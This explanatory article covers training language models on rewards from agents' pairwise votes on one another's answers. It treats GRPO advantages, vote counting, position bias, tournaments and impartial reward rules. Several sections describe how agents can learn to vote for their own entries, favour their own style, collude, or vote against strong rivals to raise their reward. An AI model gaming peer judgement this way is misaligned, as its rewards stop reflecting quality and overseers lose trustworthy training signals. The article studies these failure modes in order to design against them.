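# Training language models on rewards from agents' pairwise judgements of one another

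## How a group of agents can supply its own reward

Peer-judged training is a form of reinforcement learning for language models. Several agents answer the same task, each agent compares the others' answers in pairs and votes on them, and the training program turns the votes into a reward for every agent. The agents may be separate models or copies of the same model. The method suits tasks without an answer key, and it doesn't need humans or a stronger model to grade the answers. Whether it produces better answers or only answers that the group likes depends a good deal on how the voting works.

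### From a reward to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model uses its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to assign a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, and each finished answer receives a single number, the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of high-reward answers more probable.

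Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the rule that most current methods share. For an answer with tokens a₁ … a_T to a prompt s, it comes to

change in weights ∝ advantage × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | s, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the policy gives each token, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the log of that probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the whole answer more likely next time, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves it alone.

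The advantage is the reward measured against some baseline. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Raw rewards would then push up every answer that scored above zero, good and bad alike, and only the difference in the size of the pushes would carry any lesson. A baseline takes out much of this noise, and Lambert shows that it leaves the expected update unchanged so long as it does not depend on the answer itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains an extra copy of the model to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the extra copy. It draws several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward, which gives the group-relative advantage. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) writes it out as

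advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

with r̄ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take four attempts at a mathematics problem, one of them right, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Had all four been wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. All the tokens of an answer share its advantage, so GRPO promotes or demotes whole answers and cannot single out the sentence that made the difference. It also caps how far one batch of answers can move the probabilities.

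When the rewards in a group barely differ, σ is small, so dividing by it turns small differences into large advantages. Lambert reports a 2025 proposal to drop the division for this reason, although this gives less weight to hard problems that only one or two attempts solve. When rewards come from votes instead of checked answers, the division can likewise magnify a narrow and possibly accidental majority.

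### Who does the judging

For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward by checking the result. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, point out that such training typically relies on known answers, which rules out tasks whose solution nobody knows. They instead train on optimization problems, where running the model's code produces a score even though the best possible score is unknown. But running code can't score a short story or a piece of ethical advice. Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, see two sources of judgement for such tasks, namely people, who are expensive and often inconsistent, and language models, which are cheap and unreliable.

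The judge can be a separate language model outside the group that writes no answers and does not change during training. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a comparison method of this general type, in which a judge compares all the answers to a query in pairs and GRPO uses each answer's win rate (the share of its comparisons that it won) directly as the reward. The reward is calculated as in peer voting, except that the outside judge casts the votes. The usual objection is that the trained model can get no better than the judge's ability to recognise a good answer, and that any bias in the judge, such as a preference for long answers, persists throughout training.

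A model can also judge itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes and adapts Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method in which the policy scored its own candidate answers one by one and the scores became training preferences. The adaptation uses a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, which makes it nearly an outside judge. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a scheme for software-engineering agents, the judge is the current policy, so it changes with every update. A checking program first sorts the attempts into passes and failures, and the policy compares only attempts within the same group, so it can never prefer a failure to a pass.

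Without such an anchor, self-judging is circular. Sui and Hooi cite earlier work in which a self-rewarding model's answers grew from about 1,000 to 2,500 characters. They take this as a sign that the judge had come to favour longer answers. Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025) add in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* that a single model tends to favour its own output, and that its samples are too similar to offer much choice between good and bad.

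The remaining option is for agents to judge one another, and its advocates give several reasons for it. It needs no human labels, which is the main motive Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025) give in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*. The judges are themselves in training, so their judgement may improve along with their writing, though Sui and Hooi stress that most earlier methods assume this improvement without training for it. In a group, one judge may also catch a weakness that another overlooks. Only this last reason favours peers in particular, since an outside language model needs no human labels either, and a model that judges itself also changes as it trains.

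Hernandez and colleagues found some evidence that several viewpoints help. Their panel of three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, raised its average score on fifteen benchmarks from 48% to 57% after the members had graded and learned from one another's answers. A member that lacked an ability, such as reading text in images, could acquire it from members that had it. The panel also did better than a self-rewarding method on the benchmarks used to compare them, but this is weak evidence for the value of peers because the panel had about 300,000 training examples in its first round, against 17,000 for the other method. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *CoMAS*, training small models on a common set of 2,000 problems. The results slightly favoured peers. When a single trained agent worked alone, self-rewarding changed its score on each of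 seven benchmarks by less than one percentage point in either direction, while learning from peers gained at most 2.2 points. Both studies used scores, whereas this method uses pairwise votes.

Sui and Hooi trace learning from human feedback to Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on people's preferences in 2017. Researchers later applied the technique to summarization and instruction following, and ChatGPT made it widely known. Usually, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. In 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* used the policy itself as the judge, and a successor, meta-rewarding, also had the model judge its own judgements. In 2025, several systems gave the judging to groups of agents, including the pool of models in Sparta Alignment, the panel of Hernandez and colleagues, CoMAS, and *Multi-Agent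 Evolve*, where three agents come from one base model and one of them acts as judge. CoNL, which Sui and Hooi published in January 2026, is the closest of these to the method described here, since its agents vote on pairs and train on the result. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a group, but without votes. Its models answer in turn, and each learns from a combined final answer that serves as the reference.

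### From entries to an update, with four agents

Training on peer votes follows the same stages for every task. Each agent first writes an entry, the answer it submits for judgement. The agents then read one another's entries and vote, and one judge's votes on a task make up its ballot. The training program collects the ballots and reduces them to one score per entry. It then computes rewards from the scores. The rewards may equal the scores or include other terms, such as a penalty for an unreadable vote. Finally, the program converts the rewards to advantages and updates the weights.

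Suppose that four agents, A, B, C and D, have each written an entry for the same prompt. Four entries make six possible pairs. Each agent judges the three pairs that leave out its own entry. Writing B>C for "B's entry is better than C's", the ballots are:

- A votes B>C, B>D, C>D.
- B votes A>C, A>D, D>C.
- C votes A>B, A>D, B>D.
- D votes B>A, A>C, C>B.

There are twelve votes in all. Each of an entry's three rivals compares it with another entry twice, so every entry has six comparisons to win or lose.

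| Entry | Wins on A's ballot | Wins on B's ballot | Wins on C's ballot | Wins on D's ballot | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |

D's ballot is circular (B over A, A over C, C over B), so it gives each rival exactly one win and doesn't help rank them against each other. The order comes from the other three ballots, which partly disagree. B puts D above C, while A puts C above D.

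If the win rates are used directly as rewards (other scoring rules exist), the group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. The advantages are then roughly +1.26 for A, +0.63 for B, −0.63 for C and −1.26 for D. The update makes the text of A's and B's entries more probable and the text of C's and D's entries less probable. Its push is twice as strong for A and D as for B and C.

With complete ballots, a group's win rates always average 0.5, as they do here, because each vote gives out one win and one loss, or two halves for a tie. Four excellent entries can therefore receive the same rewards as four dreadful ones. In the mathematics problem above, the model learned nothing from four wrong answers. Under peer voting, the least bad of the four gets a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely. This can be useful where the least bad answer is a step towards a good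 one. But because the average is fixed, the rewards during training can't show whether the group as a whole is improving. Measuring that requires testing the agents against something outside the group.

### One shared policy or several models

A, B, C and D could be four models or one. In a shared policy, all the agents run on the same trained weights and differ only in their prompts or in the random sampling of tokens. CoNL works like this, and Sui and Hooi give the copies personas such as a "rigorous analyst" and a "skeptical reviewer", partly for variety and partly to make collusion less likely. Xue and colleagues give each agent its own weights, and their design allows each to use a different foundation model. Separate weights do not guarantee different judgements, though. In their main experiments, Xue and colleagues started all four agents from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct,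 whereas the panel of Hernandez and colleagues combined Mistral, Llama 3 and Vicuna, three language models of different origin.

The incentives differ because the updates apply to different sets of weights. Under a shared policy, all four advantages from the example update the same weights. On the next task, all four agents write a little more like A and B did and a little less like C and D, so A gains no advantage over D from having beaten it. The agents also judge with these weights, so training on the entries changes how they vote even if the votes themselves earn no reward. All the judges then share any mistaken preference, and the same weights are trained to write entries that satisfy it. How independent the four votes are depends on how much the prompts and random sampling make them differ.

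If the agents have separate weights, training moves A's model towards what A wrote and D's model away from what D wrote, but D's model does not learn what A did well. The agents are also lasting rivals. If a model's reward can rise when a competitor loses, and that reward also trains the text of its ballots, then training can favour votes against strong competitors regardless of the quality of their entries. The advantage of separate weights is that models with different histories are more likely to make different mistakes, and the case for several points of view depends on this.

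Models with separate weights can still learn from the same comparisons. Hernandez and colleagues take the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each question and fine-tune every member of the panel to prefer the higher-scored one, regardless of which members wrote them. Jiang and colleagues likewise train every model in their pool on the outcome of every contest. A model that loses in such a scheme learns from the answer that beat it, so losing puts it at less of a disadvantage than it would if the reward applied only to its own text.

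## Collecting the comparisons: what judges see and how many pairs they judge

In the example with four agents, each vote picked the better of two entries. Several recent training methods also ask for comparisons, although marking every entry out of ten would take fewer questions and indicate how much better one entry is than another. They use comparisons mainly because a language model's marks are unreliable in the situation that training creates.

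### Why compare instead of score

Marks are only useful if the judge applies the same scale each time. In *ArenaRL*, a method for training agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that as the model improves, its attempts at a task become more alike and their marks crowd into a narrow band, say 0.8 to 0.9. When the team had a judge mark the same attempts repeatedly, the marks for one attempt varied about as much as the marks for different attempts. GRPO then magnifies this noise when it divides by the standard deviation. A judge comparing two attempts sees both at once, so it doesn't need a stable scale.

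Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested whether the same judge is more accurate when comparing than when scoring. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged 2,046 short text descriptions of how a simulated spacecraft flew from some moment until the end of its landing attempt. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions two at a time, and ranked batches of about seven. The comparisons and rankings allowed ties. Yu then checked whether the judge had put each pair in the same order as the simulator's reward, counting a tie as half right.

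| | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of scoring | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy of ranking | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of comparing two | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Ranking's lead over scoring, in points (95% interval) | 7.2 (5.5 to 9.0) | 10.5 (8.5 to 12.5) |
| Comparing's lead over scoring, in points (95% interval) | 8.2 (5.3 to 11.2) | 9.9 (6.2 to 13.6) |
| Pairs with equal scores | 47% | 50% |

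Direct comparison covered 823 pairs and the other two formats covered 6,792. Much of scoring's shortfall against ranking comes from ties, shown in the last row. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and another 274 a 0, so half of its pairs had equal marks, whereas its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs. On the pairs that the marks did separate, accuracy works out at about 63% for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash. That is not far below the accuracy of ranking, although these were probably the easier pairs.

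An accuracy of 65% is still modest. The rankings were essentially always right when only one of two landers crashed, but every format was close to guessing when the two were nearly tied. Some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable, because the judges' instructions did not mention that the simulator withholds its landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly. The test used an outside judge and short factual descriptions, so it is only indirect evidence about agents judging one another's essays.

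Comparisons discard the size of a difference. Yu gives the example of a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a gamble that yields 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The gamble wins 90% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favours it, although its average reward is −1.1. An agent whose advice is usually a little better but occasionally disastrous would benefit in the same way. Using scores instead does not automatically prevent this. In Yu's test of a similar gamble, GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation also selected the option with the lower average in all 20 runs.

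### The question put to the judge

The judge first needs enough information to tell good from bad. In a failed experiment by Yu, a lander had to come down on the left half of the pad, and Flash-Lite's rankings were the only source of reward. The judge had picked the left landing in 98% of test pairs before training, but all five training runs ended with a policy that crashed every time. Early on, nearly every pair consisted of two crashes, and the descriptions left out the speed and leg contact that distinguish a near-landing from a hard impact. Once the descriptions included these details, all five runs learned to finish on the left, but the landers came down safely in only 27% of episodes, compared with 92% when the comparisons were error-free. The judge was still close to guessing between similar crashes. Untrained agents will also produce many weak entries, so a test of the judges should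 include pairs in which both entries are weak.

For agents that use tools, the designer must also decide whether judges see only the final answer or also the work behind it. Zhang and colleagues include the reasoning and tool calls, so that an agent can lose a comparison for a careless search even if its answer reads well.

Showing authors' names matters more when agents judge one another than when one outside judge does, because an agent that recognises a rival could vote against it, or trust its past success instead of reading the entry. Neutral labels such as "entry 1" avoid this if the program reassigns them for every task. Otherwise, judges soon learn which agent "entry 1" is. If the agents discuss the entries before voting, the labels have to stay fixed during the discussion. Neutral labels do not disguise style, so a judge may still favour writing like its own (self-preference).

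**Other judges' votes.** Suppose that three judges each pick the better entry 65% of the time, roughly the accuracy in Yu's test. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 72% of the time. If the second and third judges copy the first vote, the majority is right 65% of the time, no better than a single judge. Seeing other votes can help when another judge has noticed a real error, but reading that judge's criticism with the verdict removed gives the same help. Secret votes also let the program run all the judges at once. CoNL has a blind ranking step, whose effect is discussed with the rewards for judging.

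**One pair or a whole ballot.** A program can call the judge separately for each pair, or show it all the entries and ask for every verdict in one reply, as a ballot. A ranking is the most compact form of ballot, and it rules out circular votes like D's in the earlier example. In Yu's test, ranking was nearly as accurate as direct comparison. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) also trains a judge on problems with checkable answers, then rewards a model with that judge's comparative verdicts on several answers at once. The drawback of a ballot is that misreading one entry can affect the verdict on every pair that contains it, and an unreadable reply can make the whole ballot unusable.

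**Ties.** The judge in *Tournament-GRPO* must always name a winner, while Yu's could answer "SAME". This matters most when all the entries are about equally good. If the judges call every pair a tie, all win rates are 0.5 and the model learns nothing from the task, which is appropriate. If they have to choose, chance spreads out the win rates and the model trains on noise. A program that allows ties also has to handle them correctly. Zhang and colleagues use numerical scores within each comparison, and when the two scores are equal, their published algorithm advances whichever entry comes second in the pair.

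### Position bias

Language models often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Lin (2026) reports a strong case in *Reels-RSI*, from work on a program that makes short explanatory videos. After a model rewrote the program's instructions, a judge compared videos made with the old and new versions. The new version won 11 of 12 votes on the topics used for the rewrite and 8 of 12 on other topics. But each topic had three votes in alternating order, and the new version appeared second in two of them. When Lin repeated the judging, the new version won all 48 votes when it appeared second but only 14 of 24 when it appeared first.

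This judge picked the second video 81% of the time, and two other judges, also Claude models, did so 67% and 62% of the time. The 81% somewhat overstates the bias, because the new version came second more often and may have been better. Weighting the two orders equally gives about 71%. Lin concludes that there is no statistical support for the new version, since winning 14 of 24 votes could easily be luck. That test is harsh, because the bias worked against the new version in those votes. With both orders weighted equally, the new version won five topics, tied three and lost none, so a preference for it is plausible but much weaker than 11 to 1.

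The usual remedy for position bias is to ask about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A judge that always picks the second entry then gives each entry one vote, while a judge with a firm preference picks the same entry twice. Zhang and colleagues do this for every comparison and add up the two sets of scores, so a fixed bonus for one position cancels out. This doubles the number of votes, and the program needs a rule for pairs where the two orders produce different picks.

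Asking only once, with the entries in random order, takes less compute. Yu proves that a position bias unrelated to the content of the entries makes the update noisier but leaves its average direction unchanged. In a simulated landing task, position bias that reversed about a quarter of the labels lowered the final score only from 262 to 250, while the same proportion of random errors lowered it to 70. The proof requires that the order does not depend on what the agents wrote. If the program listed entries in the order they were finished, short ones would tend to come first, and position bias would reward or penalize brevity.

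### How many votes a full comparison takes

Suppose that every agent votes on every pair that leaves out its own entry. N entries make N(N−1)/2 pairs, and for each pair there are N−2 agents that wrote neither entry. The number of votes is therefore

N(N−1)(N−2)/2

which is 12 for 4 agents, 168 for 8 and 1,680 for 16. Asking in both orders doubles these figures. The total grows roughly with the cube of the group, so going from 8 agents to 16 multiplies it by ten.

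Giving each judge all its pairs in one ballot reduces the reading but not the number of votes. With one pair per call, 16 agents read 3,360 entries in total, because each judge reads every rival's entry 14 times. With one ballot per judge, they read 240. But when the entries are long reports, a judge may not be able to handle fifteen of them well in one prompt.

Another way to reduce the number of labels is to compare fewer pairs. Choosing only a few pairs at random can lower performance, as Yu found in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with groups of eight attempts. Comparing every pair at every tenth time step kept 99% of the performance with a tenth of the labels. Giving each attempt a single random opponent at every step used about 15% of the labels but kept only 81% of the performance, because an attempt's advantage then depends heavily on which opponent it gets. In the landing task,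 both methods kept almost all of the performance. The designs below choose their pairs more carefully. Their published tests use one outside judge, so they don't show how well the designs would work with voting peers.

### Comparing every entry with one pivot

In the pivot design, the judge compares every other entry with one common reference, which Zhang and colleagues call the anchor. They produce the anchor by having the model choose its most probable token at every step, and they draw the other N−1 attempts with more randomness for variety. The judge scores both entries in each comparison. The anchor's final score is its average over all its comparisons, and the program ranks the whole group by score. Eight attempts need 7 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

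The weakness is that the other attempts are never compared with each other. If two of them comfortably beat the pivot, only their scores can separate them, which brings back the problem of marking on a scale. Plain votes lose more information, since a judge can only place each attempt above, below or level with the pivot. The choice of pivot then matters a great deal, because every other attempt will beat a very weak one, leaving them unranked.

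### Tournaments

Zhang and colleagues use the pivot comparisons to seed a knockout tournament, ranking the eight attempts from 1 to 8 by their pivot scores. The first round pairs 1 with 8, 2 with 7, 3 with 6 and 4 with 5, in a bracket where the top two seeds can meet only in the final. The final ranking depends on how far each attempt got, with accumulated scores separating those that lost in the same round. Rewards fall in equal steps from 1 for the winner to 0 for the last-placed attempt. The seeding takes 7 comparisons and the knockout another 7, and each comparison presents the pair in both orders.

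They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with each design and measured how often its travel plans beat a set of reference plans. Before this training, the model's plans won 16.4% of the time.

| Design, with 8 attempts | Pairs compared | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
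| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that its rankings are nearly as accurate, but a trained model's win rate measures ranking accuracy only indirectly. The 0.4-point gap is also an average over five kinds of travel task, with the knockout ahead on two and behind on three. Group size made a larger difference. With 16 attempts instead of 8, the knockout reached 41.8%.

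Ordinary GRPO, with the same judge giving scores, ended at 16.4%, no better than before training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to scoring, because the judge saw only the final answers when scoring but also saw the reasoning and tool use in the tournament. The training judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two evaluators. In a separate check, model and human verdicts agreed 73.9% of the time.

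*Tournament-GRPO* runs repeated knockout tournaments without seeding. The program shuffles eight attempts, pairs them off and gives a point to each winner, and the winners continue until one remains. After one tournament the champion has 3 points, the runner-up 2 and the losing semi-finalists 1 each. The other four attempts are tied on zero, possibly including a good one that met the eventual champion in the first round. So the program runs several tournaments with new draws, adds up the points and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. In a variant, the judge picks the best two from groups of four, which takes 3 calls per tournament instead of 7.

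The test task was writing research reports using web search. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the reports, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the training rewards and the scores below.

| Source of reward | Judge calls per query | Training time | Score after one pass through the data | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.25 | 50.57 |
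| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.33 | 55.04 |

The best result after two passes was 55.09, from eight tournaments with groups of four, while the best of the scoring methods reached 50.71. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results do not improve steadily with more tournaments. Using three tournaments gave the best result after the first pass and the worst after the second. Four of the ten tournament settings finished below the method that compared every pair, so the best setting's lead is partly due to the number of settings tried. A different judge's evaluation of the models from the first pass gives better evidence that tournaments can match exhaustive comparison. The four tournament-trained models scored between 38.6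 and 43.1, against 35.5 for the model trained on every pair. One possible reason is that the 28 calls needed to compare every pair cover each pair only once, in one order, whereas repeated tournament draws vary both the opponents and the order.

If peers cast the votes, every comparison in these designs can have up to N−2 judges. That gives the following totals for one order:

| Agents | Every pair, all eligible judges | Every pair, one judge each | Pivot, all eligible judges | Seeded knockout, all eligible judges |
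|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 168 | 28 | 42 | 84 |
| 16 | 1,680 | 120 | 210 | 420 |

With four agents, the seeded knockout takes six matches, the same number as judging every possible pair. In larger groups, giving each pair a single judge takes the least compute, but no second judge can then correct the first. If one of the agents wrote the pivot, that agent has nothing to judge, because its own entry is in every pair. A knockout is also slower, because the program has to collect all the votes in one round before it can draw up the next.

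## Leaving an agent's own entry out of its ballot

The vote counts so far leave out every pair that contains the judge's own entry. This is a different rule from never pairing an entry with itself. Such a pair carries no information because the two texts are identical. A sensible judge calls it a tie, and a judge that has to name a winner reveals only its position bias. In a self-comparison, the judge compares its own entry with a different one. Its vote may be informative, since an author sometimes knows a weakness in its answer that others overlook, but the author also has an interest in the result.

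### Self-votes in the example with four agents

Suppose A, B, C and D each vote on all six pairs, including the three that contain their own entry. Every entry then has twelve comparisons instead of six. If all four always vote for themselves, each gets three extra wins from its own ballot and three extra losses from its rivals' ballots. In the last column below, only D always votes for itself, while A, B and C judge their own pairs by the order A>B>C>D.

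| Entry | Own pairs left out | All four vote for themselves | Only D votes for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 (0.83) | 8/12 (0.67) | 10/12 (0.83) |
| B | 4/6 (0.67) | 7/12 (0.58) | 7/12 (0.58) |
| C | 2/6 (0.33) | 5/12 (0.42) | 3/12 (0.25) |
| D | 1/6 (0.17) | 4/12 (0.33) | 4/12 (0.33) |

When every agent votes for itself, the ranking stays the same, but the win rates move closer together. In a group of N agents, each win rate's distance from 0.5 shrinks to (N−2)/N of what it was. In a group of four, this halves the gap between first and last, from 0.67 to 0.33, while a group of eight keeps three quarters of its gap. GRPO undoes the shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. Universal self-voting therefore does little harm beyond wasting votes.

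Self-voting does more harm when only some agents do it. If only D votes for itself, C's advantage falls from −0.63 to −1.10 and D's rises from −1.26 to −0.73, which puts D ahead of C. The update then pushes harder against C than against D, even though the other judges preferred C.

Training can teach agents to vote for themselves without any agent planning it. If the reward for an agent's entry is also used to train its ballot text, each vote for itself adds 1/12 to its win rate, and the update makes such votes more likely. Under a shared policy, all four copies would learn the habit together. Agents with separate weights may learn it at different speeds, so for a while only some would vote for themselves.

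### How strongly models prefer their own answers

Even without such training, models may show self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, or output like its own, more than quality warrants. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be ranking them correctly.

One solution is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without authors' names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest.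 Since each answer has seven rivals, a gain of 1.22 positions adds about 17 percentage points to its win rate on the ballot of the model that wrote it. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, used the same approach for coding agents. They took sessions by two models of similar quality, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had both models judge the same 157 comparisons. The judges picked different winners in 23% of the comparisons. Each judge preferred its own side in 18%, and each preferred the other side in 5%. The bias depended heavily on the criterion. The judges disagreed 11 times about which agent was more pleasant to work with, and each favoured its own side every time. They disagreed five times about which agent followed instructions better, and each favoured its own side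 in three of those cases. Criteria in peer voting will often resemble pleasantness.

Holding the answer fixed controls for its quality, but not for the judge's beliefs. A model that is mistaken about a drug dose will write the wrong dose and later approve of it, even if it doesn't favor its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter baseline for questions that the judge itself answered wrongly. It compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. The distinction matters less for training, because mistaken beliefs and self-preference both lead the judge to reward the wrong dose.

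A judge can favour its own answer without knowing which one it wrote, and style is a likely reason. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this on a task whose outputs were selections instead of written text, which left no style to recognise. When authorship was hidden, the judges no longer favoured their own selections and showed a small bias against them. When labels were added, the judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered the scores of those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them.

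Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, found that revealing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 positions. The two results are compatible because a model's name is a different cue from a label marking an answer as the judge's own. Hiding authorship is still sensible, but on this evidence it will not remove self-preference from votes on written answers.

The strength of the bias also varies between models, and as D's case showed, uneven bias does the most damage. *UDA* (2025) compares judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers, and reports differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. A group of different models could therefore include some judges that favour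 their own answers and others that mark them down.

### What the exclusion rule requires

If agents can't judge pairs that include their own entries, at least three agents are needed. With two, both have an entry in the only pair, so neither can judge it. With three, each pair has only one judge, so no one can outvote a mistaken judgement. For two judges to be able to outvote a third on every pair, there must be at least five agents.

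Every entry should also appear in the same number of comparisons. With complete ballots, that number is (N−1)(N−2), or six in the example. If A's ballot is missing, A still has six comparisons but B, C and D have only four each. The program then has to score entries by the share of comparisons they won, because a count of wins would favour A.

A drawback of this rule is that the strongest author may also be the best judge, and the rule removes that agent's vote from every pair that contains its own entry.

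In Jiang and colleagues' Sparta Alignment, two models from a pool of ten answer each prompt, and only the other eight may judge. Sui and Hooi's CoNL has no such rule. Its prompt for the first ranking tells agents that they may include themselves. The prompt for the final ranking, which determines the reward for answers, asks agents to rank all agents' solutions and neither allows nor forbids self-comparisons. CoNL still limits the conflict of interest by rewarding the text of each agent's final ranking for agreeing with the majority, not for the success of the agent's own answer.

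Sui and Hooi also ran CoNL with only two agents, where every vote must be a self-comparison. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, the correlation between the group's scores and correctness was 0.62, against 0.78 with four agents. The two agents must often have voted against their own answers, because if both had always voted for themselves, every contest would have tied and the scores could not have separated right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a model can find a definite error in its own argument. The comparison with four agents doesn't isolate the effect of self-comparisons, since a larger group also has more judges and more answers. A better test would run four agents with and without self-comparisons, which Sui and Hooi did not try.

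*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for ranking models by how well their answers fit a written set of values. The paper describes the judge as a third model, but its formal definition only forbids pairing a model with itself. The published algorithm draws the judge at random from all the models, including the two being compared. With eight models, one of those two would be the judge a quarter of the time. EigenBench only evaluates models, so no model learns to exploit this, but self-preference can still distort the ranking.

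### Rules under which no agent can gain from its own votes

A reward rule is impartial if no agent's votes can change that agent's own reward. Win rates are impartial once the program leaves each agent's own entry out of the pairs that agent judges. B's three votes can raise or lower the scores of A, C and D, but B's own score of 4 out of 6 comes entirely from their ballots.

When the voting rule is impartial, an agent's reward doesn't depend on how it votes, so training its ballot on that reward adds noise but doesn't, on average, push the agent towards any kind of vote. This is the same reason that a baseline independent of the answer leaves the expected update unchanged. The reward can become dependent on the agent's votes again if the program processes the win rates further, for example by dividing by a standard deviation that the agent's votes on its rivals have changed.

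Economists and computer scientists had already studied such rules for groups that divide money or choose a winner among themselves. They assume that each participant cares only about its own share or chance of winning, and they ask what else an impartial rule can achieve.

In *Impartial Division of a Dollar* (2008), de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman let each participant report the relative shares that the others deserve. They look for an impartial rule that pays out the whole dollar and follows the reports whenever they are all consistent with a single division. Such a rule exists for four or more participants, but not for three.

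A short example shows why three are too few. Suppose that:

- A reports that B and C deserve equal shares.
- B reports that A and C deserve equal shares.
- C reports that A deserves twice as much as B.

A's share can depend only on the reports of B and C. Those reports fit only one division, which gives A, B and C 2, 1 and 2 parts out of 5. If A's report agreed with this division, the rule would have to give A two fifths. Because A's report must not affect A's share, A gets two fifths whatever it reports. The same reasoning gives B a quarter and C a third. The shares add up to about 98.3 cents, and the rule cannot give anyone the remaining 1.7 cents without breaking one of its conditions. With a fourth participant, a rule can calculate three of the shares without using the report of the participant who gets the remainder.

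Win rates avoid this problem even with three agents. They are impartial, and with complete ballots they always add up to N/2. But votes don't record how much better one entry is than another. If all the judges think that A's entry is ten times as good as B's, win rates cannot reflect that, so they do not meet the requirement to follow unanimous reports.

In *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2011), each agent can support as many of the others as it likes. An impartial rule must then select a fixed number of agents, fewer than the whole group, whose total support is close to the highest possible. The paper proves that no deterministic impartial rule can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of that maximum.

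To prove this for one winner, suppose that A and B support each other and there is no other support in the group. The rule must choose A or B, since anyone else would have no support. Say that it chooses A. If B withdraws its support for A, B is the only agent with any support, so the rule must choose B. B has won by changing its own vote, so the rule is not impartial.

The program can avoid this problem by splitting the agents at random into two groups, picking one group at random and choosing the member with the most support from the other group. Only votes from agents outside the chosen group count, and those agents cannot win. The most popular agent is in the chosen group half the time, and on average half of its supporters are in the other group. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter of the maximum support. With a suitable number of groups, this guaranteed share approaches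 100% as the number of winners grows.

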